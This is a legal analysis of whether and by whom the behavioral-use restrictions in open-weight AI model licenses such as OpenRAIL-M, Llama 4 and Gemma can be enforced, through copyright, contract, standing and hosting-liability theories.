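# Who can enforce the behavioral terms in AI model licenses

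## What the terms say and what a claimant must show

An AI model license is the legal text a developer publishes with a trained model to set out what others may do with it. Many of these licenses contain behavioral terms, which forbid certain uses, such as harassment, deception or weapons work, or require certain conduct, such as telling readers that a machine wrote a text. These terms matter most for open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers, and run the model on their own equipment.

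A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close an abuser's account. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these controls over copies that other people run. The developer can still train the model before release to refuse harmful requests, and Meta reported extra safety training for its newest open-weight model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the file. Some licenses reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but that right is hard to use against a copy running on a computer with no connection to the developer. The developer must then rely on the license and whatever general law already applies to the user.

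In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell argued that developers give up some control when they release their work, and that no license returns all of it. He thought a credible threat of a lawsuit can still deter people who read the terms and know that someone could find them. But the threat is credible only if somebody has the right to sue, and these licenses are vague about who does.

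### Which models carry behavioral terms

Standard open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use the material for any purpose if they keep the required notices. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) dates the idea of adding behavioral terms for AI to 2018. That idea grew into the Responsible AI License (RAIL) family, which permits use and sharing subject to a list of restrictions. Responsible AI Licenses, the volunteer initiative that coordinates the family, requires every RAIL license that permits derivative works to extend its restrictions to those works.

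BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, had used Apache 2.0 for the resources behind its language model BLOOM. In May 2022 it wrote a modified license for the model itself, and in August it generalized that license into OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can attach to a model. "Open" here means that people may use, change and share the model freely as long as they keep the behavioral restrictions. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a close variant, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M. According to Responsible AI Licenses, the variant has a different preamble and drops the restrictions on impersonation and on publishing machine-made content without disclosure.

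RAIL licenses spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under RAIL licenses in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. The last figure was 24.0% of all licensed repositories, and another 3,566 used Meta's Llama 2 license, which has its own behavioral terms. Text-to-image models were the most common type, which the researchers attributed to Stable Diffusion's release under a RAIL license.

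A later count, in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), covered 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. Behavioral terms covered 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licenses. These percentages only make sense as shares of the licensed models, so roughly 78,000 models had behavioral terms. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models, but the share had fallen by about half since January 2024.

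Among the better-known model families, McDuff and colleagues list Llama, Gemma, Falcon, DBRX, MiniMax-01 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large as having behavioral terms. Mistral's models, IBM's Granite, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi came under open-source licenses without such terms. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the plain MIT license.

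In 2026 several large American developers also moved away from behavioral terms. On April 2, Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0, so that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". NVIDIA (2026) issued an Open Model Agreement the same day. It has no list of forbidden uses, only a duty to obey trade and sanctions law, which can itself restrict who uses a product and for what. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released a 30-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0 in August. In October Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta describes this license as having "limited commercial terms", and the announcement mentions no behavioral terms.

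A new model's license does not replace the terms on earlier models. Gemma models released before Gemma 4 are still under the older terms, and by Google's count, people had downloaded them more than 400 million times and built over 100,000 variants by the time Gemma 4 appeared.

### The wording of three licenses

Three texts show the range of drafting. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M license (2022) is the template for much of the RAIL family. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) incorporates a separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which lists the forbidden uses. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4 and likewise incorporate a separate Prohibited Use Policy.

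| | BigScience, OpenRAIL-M | Meta, Llama 4 | Google, Gemma before Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | No use to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | No use to engage in, promote or facilitate harassment, threats or bullying | No content that facilitates harassment or bullying |
| Duties when passing the model on | Put the restrictions into one's own agreement as "an enforceable provision"; supply a copy of the license | Supply a copy of the agreement; do not "allow others" to use the model in forbidden ways | Same two duties as OpenRAIL-M |
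| Termination for misuse | None | Meta may terminate for any breach; the licensee must then delete the model | Google may terminate for any breach; the licensee must then delete the model and its derivatives |
| Governing law and courts | None stated | California law, California courts | California law, courts of Santa Clara County |
| Enforcement rights for outsiders | None stated | None stated | None stated |

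OpenRAIL-M has thirteen restrictions. Some repeat existing law, including the first, which bans any unlawful use. Others cover conduct that is often legal, such as disparaging someone or giving medical advice. When that conduct is legal, the license may be the only rule broken, so it matters a great deal who can enforce it. The thirteen restrictions do not cover weapons. Meta's longer policy does, along with military use, fraud, disinformation, malware and the removal of safety measures.

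Harassment clauses are common in the major licenses but far from universal. A public tool for generating RAIL licenses makes ten restrictions mandatory and leaves harassment optional. McDuff and colleagues found that 24% of the 308 licenses people had made with the tool by May 2025 included the clause against defaming or harassing others, and 21% included a second clause against harassment and bullying.

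A flow-down clause requires a company to pass the restrictions on. Without one, a company could modify the model and publish its version on terms that allow anything. According to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, OpenRAIL-M lets the company choose any license for its version, on the sole condition that the license includes the use restrictions. The company must also "require" its users to comply. The Llama 4 license doesn't require the company to write the restrictions into its own terms. Meta relies more on a direct agreement with each user, since anyone who uses any portion of the Llama materials agrees to be bound. OpenRAIL-M and the Gemma terms have hints of the same approach. OpenRAIL-M defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model, even through a chatbot, and the Gemma terms apply to the weights "regardless of the source" from which a person got them.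 A developer can therefore argue that it has an agreement with a user it has never dealt with, though a court might not agree that one was formed.

OpenRAIL-M doesn't make clear who may enforce its restrictions. Mitchell asked of the phrase "enforceable provision", "Enforceable by who?" Under the clause, the restrictions must be included "as an enforceable provision by You", where "You" is the distributor. "By You" could modify "enforceable", which would let the distributor enforce the restrictions, or "included", which would only make the distributor responsible for the drafting and leave enforcement open. It is also unclear whether a distributor who must "require" users to comply has to pursue those who don't, and Mitchell thought he could argue either side of that question.

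According to the preamble to OpenRAIL-M, BigScience added the restrictions "in order for the licensor to be able to enforce the license", so it plainly had the licensor in mind. But the license defines "Licensor" to include people who have rights in the model or distribute it, which might cover a company that publishes a modified version. The Meta and Google terms give only Meta and Google the power to terminate. Meta also provides an email address where anyone can report a violation, but its policy doesn't commit it to acting on reports.

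Termination gives a licensor a second basis for a claim. Once Meta or Google ends a license, anyone who keeps using the model does so without the permission the license gave. BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, by contrast, makes the copyright grant "irrevocable". Only a patent lawsuit by the licensee ends any license under its text, and it ends only the patent license. A developer that releases a model under OpenRAIL-M would therefore have to argue that the misuse fell outside the permission from the start. Small differences in wording affect that argument. BigCode, a related project that wrote its own OpenRAIL-M for code models, made compliance with the restrictions "a condition to the grants". The BigScience text puts the restrictions under a heading about conditions, but the operative words are "You agree not to use". The Llama 4 license uses both kinds of wording. Companies with more than 700 million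 monthly users are "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" without a separate license from Meta, while everyone else's use "must comply" with law and adhere to the policy.

### Copyright claims, contract claims and standing

A license can support two kinds of lawsuit. One is a copyright claim, in which the owner must show that the defendant copied, adapted or distributed the work without permission. The license grants that permission, so a licensee who breaks a term infringes copyright only if the term limits the permission itself. Lawyers call such a term a condition. The owner can also sue someone who never agreed to the license or even saw it. For AI models, a copyright claim may fail because it is doubtful whether copyright protects weights at all.

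To win a contract claim in California, the claimant must show that a contract existed, that the claimant performed its own side or had an excuse, that the defendant broke the contract, and that harm resulted. A promise that does not limit the license's permission is a covenant, and breaking it supports only a contract claim. The claimant ordinarily needs privity, a direct contractual relationship with the defendant. The main exception is for a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit.

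By default, as Mitchell put it, the parties to an agreement can enforce it, and the owner of the intellectual property can sue for infringement. When several developers have modified a model in turn, the owner may be hard to identify. It could be an original contributor or a later one, depending on who made the parts the defendant used.

Standing is the right to have a court hear one's claim, and it has two requirements. The first is injury. A US federal court hears only claimants who have suffered, or face, a concrete harm that the defendant caused and that a judgment could remedy. State courts apply their own rules, which can be looser. The second requirement is entitlement, which means the law must give that claim to that claimant. A claimant can easily meet only one of the two. Someone harassed by a model's user has an injury but may have no claim under the license, while the developer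 is a party to the license but may struggle to show any harm of its own.

The remedies differ too. In a copyright case, the court can order the infringer to stop and can award the owner's losses and the infringer's profits. If the owner registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages, which fall within a range set by law and require no proof of loss. The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the claimant where it would have been if the contract had been performed, which may be close to nothing when the developer gave the model away. Where money would be inadequate, a court can order the defendant to do what it promised (specific performance) or to stop doing what it promised not to do (an injunction). According to Mitchell, a lawsuit against an abuser with no assets might bring a promise to stop, backed by a judge's order, with a cash value of "nil".

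### A case with five parties

Nobody had tested behavioral terms in court when McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025, so the problem is easiest to see in a hypothetical case. The following case adds a nonprofit to one from Mitchell's post, in which he is the victim.

A developer releases an open-weight model under OpenRAIL-M. A company, OtherCorp, improves the model and publishes its own version with the use restrictions included in its terms. A harasser downloads OtherCorp's version, runs it at home and uses it to produce a stream of abusive posts about a victim. A nonprofit that studies online abuse saves the posts, works out which model produced them and reports its findings to the developer and OtherCorp. It is optimistic to assume the nonprofit could identify the model, because McDuff and colleagues found tools for detecting breaches of license terms "severely lacking".

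The harasser has broken the restriction on harassment. The developer and OtherCorp have lost no money. The victim has never accepted the license and may never have heard of the model, and the nonprofit has spent staff time on the case without being a target of the abuse. Several lawsuits are imaginable:

- The developer might sue the harasser for copyright infringement or breach of contract, although the harasser got the model from OtherCorp.
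- OtherCorp might sue the harasser under its own terms.
- The developer might sue OtherCorp for failing to act against the harasser. If OtherCorp had left the restrictions out of its terms, the developer might sue over that instead.
- The victim might sue the harasser for breaking the license, or OtherCorp for not enforcing it.
- The nonprofit might sue either of them, perhaps after downloading the model and becoming a licensee itself.
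- The victim, the nonprofit or a public authority might leave the license aside and sue under some other law.

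## Suing for copyright infringement

In the five-party case, copyright would give the developer its strongest claim against the harasser, if the claim were available. A copyright claim doesn't require an agreement between the two, so it wouldn't matter that the harasser got the model from OtherCorp. But the developer would have to prove that it owns a copyright in the model, that it is the kind of owner the statute allows to sue, and that the harasser did something that the license did not permit and that copyright law reserves to the owner. The court would also have to be able to order a useful remedy.

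### Who may bring the claim

Section 501(b) of the US Copyright Act lets the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" in a work sue for infringement. The exclusive rights include copying the work, adapting it and distributing copies to the public. The legal owner is usually the author, the author's employer or someone who has acquired one of these rights. A beneficial owner is typically an author who sold the rights in return for royalties and so loses income when someone infringes.

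Under this rule, most of the people in the case can't sue. The victim and the nonprofit own no part of the copyright. Downloading the model wouldn't let the nonprofit sue, because OpenRAIL-M gives every user only nonexclusive permission, and a person with nonexclusive permission can't sue for infringement. Before the nonprofit could sue, the developer would have to transfer an exclusive right to it. OtherCorp also has only nonexclusive permission for the original model. It may own a copyright in its improvements, but it could sue only over those.

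If the model is an American work, the developer must register the copyright, or apply and be refused, before suing. A developer that registers only after the infringement has begun generally cannot recover statutory damages or legal fees, which may be the only sums worth claiming if it gave the model away.

### Conditions and covenants

Breaking a condition of a license can be copyright infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. Two appeals court rulings show how judges tell conditions from covenants.

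Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. He accused Matthew Katzer, whose company sold a competing product, of copying the project's files without the authors' names, the copyright notices and the record of changes that the project's license required. The California trial court thought the license was so broad that breaking these terms could only be a breach of contract, and it refused a preliminary injunction.

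The Federal Circuit set that decision aside in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The license allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met its terms, and under California contract law those words usually create a condition. The court also rejected Katzer's argument that a person who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect, because the required notices led users back to the project's website, where some might join the work. Both sides admitted at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate contract damages, and the court thought such license terms might be meaningless without injunctions.

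When the case went back, the trial court again refused Jacobsen an injunction because he had not shown real harm. The parties then settled, and Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v. Katzer* records that the Federal Circuit dismissed the case by agreement in February 2010 without ruling on the merits.

Later that year, the Ninth Circuit decided a case much closer to AI misuse, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, which made the game, banned such bots in its terms of use. It argued that every Glider user infringed its copyright, because running the game copies it into the computer's memory and the license did not cover play with a bot. MDY would then be liable for helping its customers infringe. The trial court agreed and, partly on other claims, entered a $6.5 million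 judgment against MDY.

One of the Ninth Circuit's two grounds for rejecting the copyright theory was the wording of Blizzard's terms. Delaware law, which governed the terms, disfavors conditions because they cause people to forfeit rights, so courts read an unclear term as a covenant. The bot ban appeared under the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", but nothing in the section made the license depend on obeying the ban, and the judges held that the heading alone did not make it a condition.

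The court's other, more fundamental ground was that breaking a license condition infringes copyright only if there is "a nexus between the condition and the licensor's exclusive rights". The judges borrowed an earlier case's example of a license that lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids reading the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches a contract, because copyright gives an author no control over reading.

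Blizzard's terms also forbade players to disrupt other people's games. The court gave the example of a player who harasses another with unwanted messages, which might break that term but would not infringe any exclusive right. If the memory copy were enough, any software company could turn whatever conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. The court left open one possible exception, for a licensee who keeps using the work without paying for it.

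*Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of how this fits with Jacobsen. The results are easy enough to reconcile, because Katzer allegedly breached the license by how he modified and distributed the files, which are acts the copyright owner controls, whereas a Glider user copied the game exactly as any other player did. The courts' reasoning is harder to square, since the Federal Circuit looked at wording and economic purpose and did not separately require a nexus. The Ninth Circuit's approach prevails in California. The Federal Circuit heard Jacobsen's appeal only because his case also involved patents, and it was trying to apply Ninth Circuit law.

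### Testing a ban on harassment

A developer can fix the wording of a clause such as "do not use the model to harass". BigScience's license relies on a heading about conditions, and Blizzard lost with a similar arrangement. BigCode's license uses an express condition, which is much closer to the "provided that" in Jacobsen's license.

Better wording doesn't create the nexus to copyright. A harasser downloads and runs the model just as a novelist would. Only the output differs, and it is not a copy of the model. The developer could reply that the harasser's computer copied the weights into memory, but Blizzard made that argument and lost. A court elsewhere in the country could follow Jacobsen and enforce a clearly worded condition, but the developer would still have to explain which of its own economic interests the harassment damaged, and its best answer might be its reputation.

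Copyright is more useful when the breach is itself an act of copying, adapting or distributing. If OtherCorp had published its version without the use restrictions, it would have distributed the model in a way OpenRAIL-M didn't permit, much as Katzer allegedly did. Copyright therefore protects the flow-down clause better than any other behavioral term. The clause ensures that the license the harasser receives bans harassment, but not that he obeys the ban.

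A developer could also try to tie the ban to adaptation. A harasser who trains the model further on abusive messages is adapting it, and a license could withhold permission to adapt it for that purpose. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a player who made a derivative work of the game without consent would infringe. It also cited a case about a licensee who used architectural plans for a project that the license did not cover. The argument is reasonable but untested, and it fails against someone who uses the model without modifying it.

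The Meta and Google terms allow termination, which seems to remove the nexus problem because the user then no longer has permission to make even the memory copy. But section 117 of the Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of a computer program make the copies needed to run it. Blizzard's players couldn't use this defense. The Ninth Circuit held that they were licensees rather than owners of their copies, because Blizzard kept title, restricted transfers and limited how people could use the game.

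Open-weight licenses also limit use, but they let people pass the model on freely, so a court could more easily find that users own their copies. However, Meta's license refers to its ownership of the Llama materials, which would help Meta. The defense also depends on whether weights count as a "computer program", which is doubtful. These questions arise only if the company discovers the misuse and decides to terminate the license.

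### What copyright holders have won with the GPL

Lawsuits over the GPL are the best evidence of how well copyright can enforce free licenses. Someone who breaks the GPL has usually distributed software without offering its source code, so the link between the breach and the copyright holder's exclusive rights is rarely in doubt. The results have depended mostly on what the claimant owned and could prove.

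BusyBox is a set of small programs that many manufacturers build into televisions, DVD players and other devices. In December 2009, the Software Freedom Law Center sued 14 electronics companies on behalf of Erik Andersen, a BusyBox developer, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, the project's nonprofit home (Software Freedom Law Center, *Best Buy, Samsung, Westinghouse, And Eleven Other Brands Named In SFLC Lawsuit*, 2009). Linux Today's *The GPL Wins Again* reported that 13 of them had settled or were in productive talks by the time the court ruled against the remaining company.

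In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc.* (2010), the federal trial court in Manhattan gave judgment by default against Westinghouse Digital after the company stopped cooperating with the exchange of evidence. Out-Law News reported that the court awarded $30,000 in statutory damages and tripled the sum to $90,000 because Westinghouse had kept distributing BusyBox after learning that this was unlawful. *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again* adds $47,865 in legal fees and costs, but also notes that the company had applied for a kind of bankruptcy in California. The court also ordered Westinghouse to hand over its televisions containing the software and to stop distributing it. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010) calls the order to stop distribution the first US injunction of its kind against a GPL violator.

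The judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks because no one defended the case to the end. It also doesn't show that a nonprofit can sue without owning rights, because Andersen was a claimant alongside the Conservancy and the court referred to his copyright when it found willful infringement.

Christoph Hellwig, who wrote parts of the Linux kernel, had less success in Germany when he sued VMware over its product ESXi with the Conservancy's support. Hellwig (2019) explained that VMware had released one component under the GPL but not the connected hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. He argued that VMware had built the whole product on Linux and so had to license all of it under the GPL.

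The Hamburg courts never decided that question. *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected* reported that Hellwig lost in the first court because he had not identified which lines in VMware's product were his. The appeal court dismissed his case on the same grounds in February 2019, according to IPKat's *Hellwig and VMware go in peace (for now)* (2019). JUN Legal, a German law firm, thought the standard was too strict because the court had turned away the witnesses and experts Hellwig offered. VMware still planned to remove the disputed code, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy's *VMware Suit Concludes in Germany* (2019).

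A contributor to a jointly built model would find it even harder than Hellwig did to show which parts were their own work. A software project's records show who wrote each line of code. But training adjusts the same weights repeatedly, and people often make new models by averaging the weights of several old ones, so nobody can identify which weights came from one person. A company that trained a model alone would avoid this difficulty, because it could claim the whole file.

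The same rule about ownership later protected companies from Patrick McHardy, a former leader of the team behind Netfilter, the firewall software in Linux. McHardy used his copyright to pursue many companies in Germany over GPL breaches. He would first ask a company to sign a promise to comply, with a penalty for any later breach, and then come back to collect the penalty when he found another breach.

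Other developers saw this as profiteering. The Netfilter team suspended McHardy in 2016, and a year later many Linux kernel developers published a statement giving violators a chance to correct a first breach and keep their license. McHardy obtained an injunction against a company called Geniatech, which appealed. According to *Opposing the Monetization of Linux*, the Cologne appeal court doubted that he was a joint author of the kernel or even of Netfilter, and he withdrew his request. In 2022 he accepted a settlement under which enforcement for Netfilter needs majority support from its core team.

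McHardy's campaign illustrates a risk for collaborative models. If each contributor can sue alone, one of them can use the license for private gain, and companies may avoid the model. Requiring a majority of contributors to approve a suit makes this abuse harder, but it also makes it harder to sue someone who uses the model to harass people.

The French company Entr'ouvert won the most money of these claimants. It wrote Lasso, a software library for login systems, and offered it under either the GPL or a paid commercial license. The telecom company Orange used Lasso in an identity system for a government website without following the GPL. The Paris courts at first refused to treat this as infringement, because French law generally bars a tort claim between parties to a contract. France's highest civil court overturned that in 2022, relying on EU rules about remedies for intellectual property.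 In February 2024 the Paris appeal court ordered Orange to pay €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral harm. Entr'ouvert had two advantages that many open-source projects lack. It clearly owned the code, and it sold licenses, so a court could estimate its losses.

Without such sales, a court may award no damages. Wolters Kluwer's *Germany: No Damages when Violating the GPL?* describes a suit against a German university that had offered GPL software to its students. The first court was ready to award what the university would have paid for a license. The appeal court in Hamm agreed that the university had infringed, but valued a license to free software at zero. Most model developers with behavioral terms would be in the same position.

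The appeal court in Karlsruhe, Germany, also refused to let outsiders enforce the GPL themselves. It held that a violator loses its rights to use and modify the software, but that a third party may not publish the violator's source code on its own authority, according to CMS's *Developments in Open Source Law in 2021 in Germany*.

### Whether copyright covers model weights

Jacobsen, Andersen, Hellwig, McHardy and Entr'ouvert all sued over code written by people, whereas no person writes a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases.

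Part of their argument is that weights have no human author. US Copyright Office guidance from 2023 requires a person to have had "creative control" over a work's expression. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who describes a picture to an artist, who then decides how it looks. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process with a large element of chance sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. A developer can make a model lean toward a political view by collecting suitable data, but this gives the developer no more control over those numbers than a prompt gives a user over how a picture is drawn.

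They also argue that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes from protection any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", however it is written down. Weights are instructions for turning an input into an output, and courts have long denied protection to the purely functional parts of software.

A serious reply relies on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. A machine produces object code, and it exists to make a computer do things, yet courts have treated copying it as infringement since the 1980s. A person who downloads a model also copies the entire file, whereas many of the cases about functional software involved a rival who copied only an interface. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates source code that a programmer wrote by hand, while training has no such text to translate. Their answer seems right for the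 bulk of a large model, though it leaves open how much human shaping would be enough for copyright protection.

Developers could also claim copyright based on how they selected their training data. Copyright can protect a creative selection and arrangement of material that nobody owns. The Copyright Office registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* as a compilation on that basis, but refused protection for its individual AI-generated images. Henderson and Lemley doubt this argument works for large models, because taking nearly everything on the web is not a creative choice. The makers of these models often start from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically.

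A small, carefully assembled dataset would have a better chance of copyright protection, but the copyright would cover only the dataset. To extend it to the weights, the developer would have to show that the model is substantially similar to the data, which is rarely true. AI companies also have little desire to make that argument, because authors use a version of it when suing them for training on their books.

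The most promising argument relies on the tuning that follows the main training run. People write sample answers, compare the model's responses, correct particular behaviors and choose which version to release. This is closer to authorship than scraping the web is, and the Copyright Office accepts that a person can own creative changes to machine-made material. But tuning still works through an automated process, and Henderson and Lemley point out that the fine-grained edits developers can make affect only a small part of what a model does. A court might therefore recognize a thin copyright in a heavily tuned model. The developer would have to show which part people had created, and could run into the same trouble as Hellwig.

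The software released with a model is easier to protect by copyright, because programmers wrote it. But that copyright is of little help against a harasser, who can run the same weights with a different program. Many such programs exist, and Henderson and Lemley expect that people could lawfully write others for a model designed to work only with its maker's code.

US courts have since confirmed the rule on human authorship without applying it to weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author. The case concerned a picture whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had named a machine as its sole creator. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2026. The Copyright Office kept to its position in a January 2025 report, concluding that prompts alone give a person too little control over the result to make them its author, but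 that copyright protects human expression that remains visible in it. Neither the ruling nor the report settles whether copyright covers the weights of a model that hundreds of engineers spent months shaping.

That uncertainty gives developers a reason not to sue. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, so a developer would have to defend its authorship at registration and again before a judge. A developer that sued one harasser and lost would weaken its position against every other user of the model, including commercial rivals, so such a case is hardly worth the risk.

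Europe offers some alternatives, though none fits weights well. EU copyright also requires a person's own intellectual creation, and Henderson and Lemley cite research that raises similar doubts about weights there. The EU has a separate database right that doesn't require creativity. It lets whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents stop others from extracting a substantial part of them.

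But a database must consist of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing apart from the rest. The EU's top court has also ruled that investment in creating data, rather than collecting existing data, does not count, and training creates the weights. The database right therefore fits a training dataset better than it fits weights. It is also generally limited to makers based in the EU, which would exclude an American developer unless a European company had made the investment.

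When a computer generates a work without a human author, United Kingdom law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, and that description fits a model developer well. But the rule covers only certain kinds of work, including literary ones, which must still be original. It isn't clear how a file of machine-made numbers could meet that test. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule.

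If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer must rely on contract, where preemption may stand in its way.

### Suing hosts and distributors

Harassers can be hard to find and may have no money, so a developer might prefer to sue the company that supplied the model. A company infringes directly if it copies or distributes a protected model without permission, as OtherCorp would if it published its version without the required restrictions. If the company only helped someone else infringe, the developer has to rely on secondary liability. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement, the main form of secondary liability.

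In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who shared music illegally. A monitoring firm had sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, and a jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court threw out the contributory claim. The majority held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. A service is tailored to infringement only if it has no substantial lawful use.

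A contributory infringement claim against a harasser's suppliers was weak even before Cox. Contributory liability requires someone else to infringe, and under the Ninth Circuit's approach a harasser who merely runs the model doesn't infringe copyright. MDY escaped contributory liability for this reason, although it sold thousands of bots and knew that Blizzard forbade them. A website that advertised a model as good for bullying would be encouraging harassment but not copyright infringement.

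The ruling matters more when an infringing copy exists. If someone uploads the developer's model to a hosting site with the use restrictions removed, and the weights have copyright protection, the upload probably infringes. Before 2026 the developer could report the file and argue that a host that left it online was liable for knowingly contributing to the infringement. On the majority's reasoning, the report no longer creates that liability, because a site full of lawfully shared models plainly has substantial lawful uses. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept open a claim for intentionally aiding infringement. They warned that the majority had left internet providers with almost no reason to act against infringing customers.

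Hosts still have reasons to act. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that a host stores the files and delivers them from its own servers, so it may infringe directly, even without knowledge or intent. The court also did not change vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can control the infringement and profits directly from it. A federal safe harbor protects hosts from all these claims if they meet its requirements, which include removing infringing files promptly after a proper notice. Ochoa therefore expects sensible hosts to keep their takedown procedures. He is less sure how courts will treat hosts outside the safe harbor, and notes that one court has already distinguished Cox. Arnold & Porter (2026), in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox*, expects profound effects on online businesses.

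A takedown notice is much cheaper than a lawsuit, and it is one of the few ways a nonprofit could help enforce the copyright without owning any of it. The copyright owner can authorize someone else to send notices, so the developer could let the nonprofit find and report copies that omit the required restrictions. But the notice must identify material that infringes copyright. If OtherCorp's version includes the restrictions, the copy on the hosting site is lawful, and the nonprofit's evidence about the harasser's posts does not identify an infringing model for the host to remove.

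## Suing for breach of contract

A ban on harassment fits contract law better than copyright law. A contract can ban conduct that copyright doesn't cover, so the developer wouldn't have to own a copyright in the weights or connect the harassment to an act of copying. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the developer would have to prove that the harasser accepted the license and that his agreement was with the developer, not only with OtherCorp. He could then argue that federal copyright law preempts the claim. Even if the developer won on all these points, it would still need a remedy worth the cost of the lawsuit.

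### Whether the user agreed

Courts apply ordinary contract rules to online terms. Under California law, the terms bind a user only if the user knew about them or had notice that a reasonable person would have seen, and then showed agreement by words or conduct. The party relying on the contract has to prove this.

The leading recent case on the West Coast is the Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). Courts routinely enforce "clickwrap", where a site presents its terms and the user clicks to accept them. They usually refuse to enforce "browsewrap", where a site treats visiting as acceptance of terms that may appear only behind a link. A "sign-in wrap" falls between the two, with the site linking to its terms and stating that some other action, such as signing up, counts as agreement. It forms a contract only if the notice is reasonably conspicuous and the user's action unambiguously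 shows assent.

Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes from ClassPass in January 2020. She later sued over charges that resumed after the pandemic closures, and ClassPass tried to send the dispute to arbitration under its terms. She had passed through three screens that mentioned those terms in small gray type with blue links. The majority held that the first screen did not give conspicuous notice and that she never clearly agreed on the other two. According to *That's a Wrap*, by the law firm Fenwick, the court also objected that the wording did not match the buttons. On one screen, for example, "signing up" meant agreement, but the button was labeled "Continue". Judge Bybee dissented because he thought Chabolla had received three clear notices and agreed three times.

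Two months later the court rejected another sign-in wrap in Godun v. JustAnswer, although one judge urged his colleagues to rethink their approach, as Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* describes. However, a federal trial judge in California later held a customer to ClassPass's terms, in a case Goldman (2026) discusses in *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation?*. Henderson and Lemley consider the requirements for a valid online contract minimal elsewhere in the country.

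Whether a developer can win a claim for breach of a model license depends largely on how the user obtained the weights. The developer has the strongest claim if it requires people to click to accept the license before downloading the weights. Meta does this for Llama in its official repositories, and so does Stability AI for Stable Diffusion. The developer must still connect the click to the person who used the model for harassment, who may have used a false name or a friend's account.

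Many other models come with a license file in the same repository as the weights. A person can download everything with one command and never open that file, which makes the arrangement look more like browsewrap. The developer could reply that people who download models expect a license. The Ninth Circuit considers whether a transaction would lead a reasonable person to expect terms, but it finds this more likely when someone opens an account for a continuing relationship. A single free download with no account gives the user less reason to look for terms.

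Actual knowledge of a contract's terms can make up for poor notice. In the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued Bright Data, which collects and sells data from websites. Bright Data had clicked to accept X's terms when it opened an account, but later argued that closing the account had freed it from them. Judge William Alsup disagreed, because Bright Data knew exactly what the terms prohibited and kept collecting data. He added that notice rules should protect many ordinary users from such contracts, but not a sophisticated company that knew the terms.

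On this reasoning, a license file would bind OtherCorp more easily than the harasser. OtherCorp copied the use restrictions into its own terms, so it can hardly deny having read them, but the developer might have no evidence that the harasser ever opened the file.

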